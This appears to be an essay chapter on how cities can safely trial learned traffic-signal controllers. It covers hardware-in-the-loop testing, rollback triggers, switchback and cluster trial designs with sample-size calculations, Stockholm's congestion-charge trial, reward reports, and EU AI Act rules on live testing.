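Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the software to the roadside unit that operates the lights, while the traffic remains simulated. These units normally run preloaded timing plans, so they need extra software before a learned controller can choose a new green every few seconds. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, built what they describe as the first test rig for this kind of control. Their program translates each choice into a standard command for a commercial unit and reads back which lights the unit is showing. The simulator SUMO then moves the cars according to those lights.

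The program delayed each command by less than a millisecond on average. Changing the lights took about 5.2 seconds, nearly all of it for the compulsory yellow and all-red periods. The program drops any new command that arrives during the change. A simulator without these periods would train a controller on a junction that reacts faster than the real one.

The program also checks each requested pair of greens against a table of conflicts. Zhang and colleagues write that a 1 in this table marks a conflicting pair, but in their printed table the 1s mark pairs that can safely run together, including all four in the experiment. The software presumably reads the table correctly, since it accepted those pairs. But a programmer who applied the written definition to the printed table would block the safe pairs and allow dangerous ones. A test on hardware should catch this kind of mistake. Signal cabinets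 also contain a separate malfunction unit that looks for conflicts, and the city should test that too.

If the lights fail to change within ten seconds, or the unit stops responding, the program sends no more commands until somebody restarts it. This is not yet a safe fallback, because the unit in this set-up changes the lights only when the program commands it to. One road would probably keep its green light while the others waited. On a street, the unit should return to the old plan by itself.

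Even established methods often lack such tests. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) reports that MaxPressure, the hand-written rule from the signal benchmark, had been tested extensively in simulation but not on actual signals in the United States. A team in Minnesota therefore ran it on a commercial roadside unit first. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining Max Pressure Traffic Signal Control to Improve Traffic Flow* (2025) reports that the rule worked with the unit in a simulation of a real junction in Hennepin County.

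In shadow mode, the controller receives live data while the old plan still runs the lights. Engineers can see whether cameras fail in fog, whether data arrive late and how often the traffic looks unlike anything in training. But drivers still see only the old plan, so shadow mode cannot show how they would respond to the controller, however long it runs. If forbidden requests occur at random, a month without one shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they occur less than about once every ten days.

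### One supervised junction

In the first live test, the controller runs one junction while an engineer watches. Before the test starts, the city can limit what the controller can do. In a simulation of a junction in Kuwait, Alsaqabi fixed the yellow light at 3 seconds and kept the phases in their usual order, so the controller learned only how long each green should last. Zhang and colleagues' rig can also enforce minimum and maximum green times, which they set at 3 and 20 seconds.

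If the controller runs four phases in a fixed order, with greens of at most 20 seconds and 5 seconds for each change, no road goes more than 80 seconds without a green. This limit holds even if the simulator was wrong about everything. A maximum green alone doesn't limit the wait if the controller can choose any phase next, because it could keep skipping a quiet side road. The drawback of a fixed order is that the controller can't skip an empty road.

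The city also needs rollback triggers, which are readings that automatically restore the old plan. A signal fault or a pedestrian wait above the limit should trigger a rollback at once. Travel time needs more care because it varies from day to day under any plan. Suppose its daily standard deviation is 10 per cent. A trigger that responds to a single day 20 per cent slower than normal would go off by chance about three times in 126 days. A trigger that responds to a weekly average 10 per cent slower than normal has a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm over the same period, if days are independent. If the controller makes journeys 15 per cent slower, the weekly trigger will catch it in the first week about nine times out of ten.

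An average can hide losses for a small group. If 900 drivers on the main road each save 10 seconds and 100 on the side road each lose a minute, the average driver saves 3 seconds. The city should therefore set separate limits on delay for side roads, buses, pedestrians and neighbouring streets. It should also check that people who need longer to cross have enough time, because they are too few to change the average noticeably.

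A trial at one junction can't show whether accidents become more common. If a typical junction has two injury collisions a year and the controller raises this to three, a trial would need to run for a year at about 39 junctions with the controller and 39 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Until a trial that large has run, the city has to rely on substitutes such as hard braking and cars running red lights, which are more frequent but less closely linked to injuries.

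### How many days a trial needs

The number of independent days needed under each plan is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of daily travel time and δ is the effect that the city wants to detect. The value 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level. The value 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning that the trial will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With σ = 10 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, n is about 63, so the trial takes 126 days, or 18 weeks. If drivers' response halves the saving to 2.5 per cent, n rises to about 251. By comparison, most of the Nashville fleet used its learned controller for only three mornings.

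These have to be independent days. A detector that reports every second produces 86,400 readings a day, but they all belong to one decision about which plan to run. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that a switchback test can produce many observations but few independent treatment assignments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that precision depends on the number of assignments, so estimates from such tests tend to vary widely.

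In a switchback test of the signals, the city randomly chooses each morning whether to run the old plan or the new controller. The whole area switches together, so untreated junctions nearby can't distort the comparison. The weakness is carry-over, when one period affects the next. A queue that forms under the old plan at 8:55 is still there if the controller takes over at 9:00. Switching overnight mostly avoids this, but drivers' habits can still carry over from one day to the next.

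Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyzed how carry-over affects the error in systems where the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. In a standard switchback test, the error shrinks with the cube root of the test's length, so halving it requires a test eight times as long. Without carry-over, the test would need to be only four times as long. Discarding the data from a burn-in period just after each switch brings that factor back close to four.

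Suppose the city switches once a week and discards the first two days after each draw. The five remaining days share that week's weather and events. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the city needs 1.8 times as many days, or about 113 per plan. At five usable days a week, that takes 23 weeks per plan, or 46 weeks in total instead of 18.

Even that trial would miss most of the behavioural response. If drivers make 5 per cent of their remaining adjustment each week, as in the earlier town with the bypass, each period must last about 45 weeks to capture nine-tenths of the adjustment. Dozens of these periods at one site would take decades. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carry-over and complex interactions between regions among the conditions that may make switchback tests unsuitable.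 Both apply here, so the city needs another design to measure performance after drivers have adjusted.

If engineers check for a significant result at five evenly spaced points during a trial and stop at the first success, the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5 per cent to about 14. They should fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each, though they don't need such evidence to roll back the controller for safety.

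### Trials across many junctions

To give drivers time to adjust, the city can leave the controller on in some places and off in others. Cluster randomisation assigns whole districts by lot, so most rerouting happens inside a district instead of between junctions with and without the controller. The sample size then depends mainly on the number of districts. If the change in travel time over a year varies between districts with a standard deviation of 6 per cent, detecting a 5 per cent effect takes about 23 districts in each group. A city with ten districts could reliably detect only effects of about 11 per cent or more, however many days it measured. To detect smaller effects, it would have to pool its trial with those of other cities.

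Phased introduction in random order, also called a stepped-wedge design, eventually gives every district the controller. With ten districts, the city could switch on two every three months. Each quarter, it compares districts that have the controller with those still waiting, which removes the effect of citywide changes such as a rise in fuel prices. When the last two districts start, the first two will have had the controller for a year, so the analysis has to allow the effect to change with time since the start. Otherwise, it will mix the large savings of the first weeks with the smaller savings that remain after drivers adapt.

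Neither design shows how the effect depends on the share of junctions the AI controls. The city can test this by randomly assigning a share to each district, then randomly choosing which junctions in the district the AI will control. This example assumes that faster junctions attract cars and send queues to neighbouring junctions.

| Share of junctions with the controller | Trip through treated junctions | Trip through untreated junctions |
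|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 minutes |
| Half | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| All | 19.5 minutes | – |

A comparison within the half-treated district suggests that the controller saves three minutes, but full deployment saves only half a minute. Untreated junctions take a minute longer than junctions in the district with no controller, and that extra minute is the interference. The synchronised car chargers in Alberta also caused trouble only when there were many of them.

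*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a way to randomise over units and time periods together, which can detect spillovers while limiting the effect of carry-over. The method was designed for online experiments on items, where switching is easy. It could help with effects that spread within hours, such as queues that move to the next junction, but it wouldn't make drivers adapt faster.

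### Stockholm's trial and vote

Stockholm tested the response of a whole city in a seven-month trial in 2006. It charged drivers for crossing a line around the centre, with prices that varied by time of day. The trial didn't involve an AI controller, but planners had the same difficulty because they had to use a transport model to predict how drivers would react to a charge the city had never tried. The charge became permanent in 2007, after a referendum.

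*Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) compared the forecasts with what happened. The planners' main concerns had been traffic at bottlenecks, the number of public transport passengers, the distance driven in the centre and extra traffic on the roads around it. The model predicted all four well enough for planning. Eliasson and colleagues also judged it considerably better than experts' unaided guesses, but warned users to keep its limitations in mind. All four are quantities of traffic or passengers, and a model can predict them well but still be wrong about how long drivers wait in queues, which a signal controller is supposed to reduce.

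Traffic fell by about 22 per cent, more than the target, according to *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, and about half of the car trips that disappeared moved to public transport. Stockholm had no identical city for comparison, but weather or fuel prices could hardly explain a drop that large. With the daily variation in the sample-size example, four days with the charge and four without would be enough to detect such a drop. Detecting a 5 per cent saving from a signal controller needs a more carefully designed trial.

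The trial also changed people's minds. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that attitudes became more negative between the decision to introduce the charge and its start. In the years after the trial began, they shifted from two-thirds against to more than two-thirds in favour. A vote before the trial would probably have rejected the charge. This change supports letting people experience a policy before voting on it, provided they can really end it. It also shows that opposition beforehand is a poor forecast of later opinion, and the same may be true of support.

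Some adaptation took longer than the trial. Cars that ran on alternative fuels were exempt from the charge until the end of 2008, and *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review after five years, found that the exemption substantially increased their sales. Few people replace a car within seven months, so a trial that short would miss most of this response. Each exempt car also weakens the charge's effect on traffic, because the charge gives its driver no reason to stay out of the centre.

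Gothenburg introduced a similar system in 2013. Its modellers used surveys about hypothetical trips to estimate what drivers would pay to save time, then raised the upper end of the range because of what had happened in Stockholm. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016) found that the forecast reductions in traffic and travel time were close to the real ones. So measuring how drivers respond in one city can help correct the model for the next, which is a good reason to publish trial results. The correction has limits. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) found that drivers adapted in similar ways in both cities, but that forecast accuracy and public support differed, partly because of differences in road layout, congestion levels and use of public transport.

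### A record that changes with the controller

Stockholm's residents could vote on the charge because they could see its prices. A learned controller's aims are harder to see, and an update can change them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. The designers would update the document when they change the system or learn how people respond to it.

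This differs from the usual documentation for machine learning, which describes a model or dataset at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues argue that such a description is not enough when a system's decisions change the data it later learns from. They cite Los Gatos, California, where routing software congested suburban streets by sending drivers through them. They also note that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the goal is to save time or fuel.

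For the city's controller, the first entry might record a reward of minus one point for each waiting car, a forecast saving of 5 per cent and a limit on extra traffic in side streets. If counts after six months showed 15 per cent more cars on one of those streets, the next entry would record the count, the decision to add a penalty for that traffic and a new forecast. Residents could then see that the city had changed the goal, and the next evaluation would not mix results from two controllers. Such changes are likely, since the CIRCLES team in Nashville revised its reward several times before the controller behaved acceptably.

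*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes, as a long-term aim, using reward reports to certify systems for particular fields and to give regulators a paper trail. The proposal is sensible, but neither paper tests whether systems with such reports cause less harm. Someone outside the project also needs the authority to act on a report and switch off a bad controller.

### European rules on live tests

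EU law already sets conditions for some live tests. The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow and doesn't trigger changes is not. Software that forecasts electricity demand is also not high-risk if separate systems handle safety.

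It is less clear whether every signal controller counts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as improving performance or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's example suggests that a city could not exclude its controller by arguing that the controller only reduces delays and that separate hardware prevents conflicting greens.

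Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a controller counts as high-risk only if its operator is also a designated "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same controller could then be high-risk in one city and not in the next, although the danger to drivers is the same. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

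The July amendment postponed many of the duties. These are the dates that matter most for a public controller.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the act, including its rules on live tests |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring systems after release |
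| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in road traffic and energy supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

The rules on testing high-risk systems already apply, but the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so it is unclear how far the testing rules bind a city before December 2027. It would be prudent for a city to follow them anyway.

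The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests outside a sandbox. The provider needs a plan that the national authority has approved. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for any damage under the usual liability laws.

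A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. If drivers make 5 per cent of their remaining adjustment each week, they complete about 74 per cent of the total adjustment in six months and 93 per cent in a year. The extension is therefore worth requesting if the city wants to learn how drivers' habits change, and monitoring has to continue after the test because drivers will still be adjusting.

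Consent is harder to obtain. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* reproduces the requirement that they first receive clear information about the test's aims and possible inconvenience. These rules suit a trial of thermostats or car chargers, but a city can't ask every driver and pedestrian before they reach a junction, and a driver who objects can withdraw only by taking another road. The act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which leaves unclear whether someone who just passes a traffic light is one.

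For road traffic, collective consent is more realistic than individual consent. A council could approve the test in public, publish the limits and triggers, give residents a way to complain, and report the results even if they are disappointing. Stockholm went further and held a referendum. None of these steps lets an individual refuse, so they justify a test only if its risks are close to those people already accept from the old signals.

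### Harm that nobody can undo

A rollback restores the old signal plan, but it can't help someone a car has already hit. Requiring that people can reverse a system's decisions has the same limit, because an engineer can't undo a green light that has already delayed an ambulance. A staged rollout therefore protects people only if the worst mistake the controller could make between checks is tolerable. At a junction, fixed safety intervals and a maximum wait can come close to ensuring this.

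If a lockdown controller imposes restrictions two weeks late, the extra infections continue to spread after officials notice the mistake. Trying the controller in one small town first limits the number of people at risk, but not the harm to each of them. It would be better to have it advise officials, as Eva did when it suggested which countries should face stricter entry rules. This is only a partial safeguard, since officials may approve advice they have no time to check.

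The opposite objection is that waiting also loses time, money or lives. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a controller would save a city 1,000 hours of travel a month and a 30 per cent chance that it would waste 1,000. Switching it on everywhere gives an expected saving of 400 hours a month. A trial in half the city saves only 200 a month, so the city gives up 1,200 expected hours over a six-month trial. But if the trial shows which case is true, the city can drop a bad controller, and its expected saving rises to 700 hours a month. That is 300 more than it would expect without the trial, so it recovers the 1,200 hours four months after the trial ends.

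If the chance of a loss were only 5 per cent, the same trial would take 54 months to save as many hours of travel as it lost. The city could then reasonably shorten it, since it would have little to learn. Both calculations assume that a city without a trial would never discover the mistake, which makes trials look somewhat better than they are. They also count only travel time, but a small risk of deaths could justify a trial even if it saved no hours.

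In an epidemic, results that take six months may come too late. An agency that can't supply everyone at once can still learn without adding delay by choosing at random which places go first. If ten towns need a new testing programme and there are enough staff to start two a week, a lottery takes no longer than any other order and allows a fair comparison between towns with and without the programme for the first month. The lottery is harder to defend if officials know which towns face the greatest danger, but they could start with those and randomise the order of the rest.

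Adding sites can shorten a trial of immediate effects, but it can't make people change their habits faster. A city that wants to know whether its AI-controlled signals still save time after two years has to keep some districts on the old plan for that long. If the early results are good, residents of those districts will ask why they must wait. The city can limit the burden by keeping only a few districts on the old plan, retuning their signals and announcing the end date when the trial begins.
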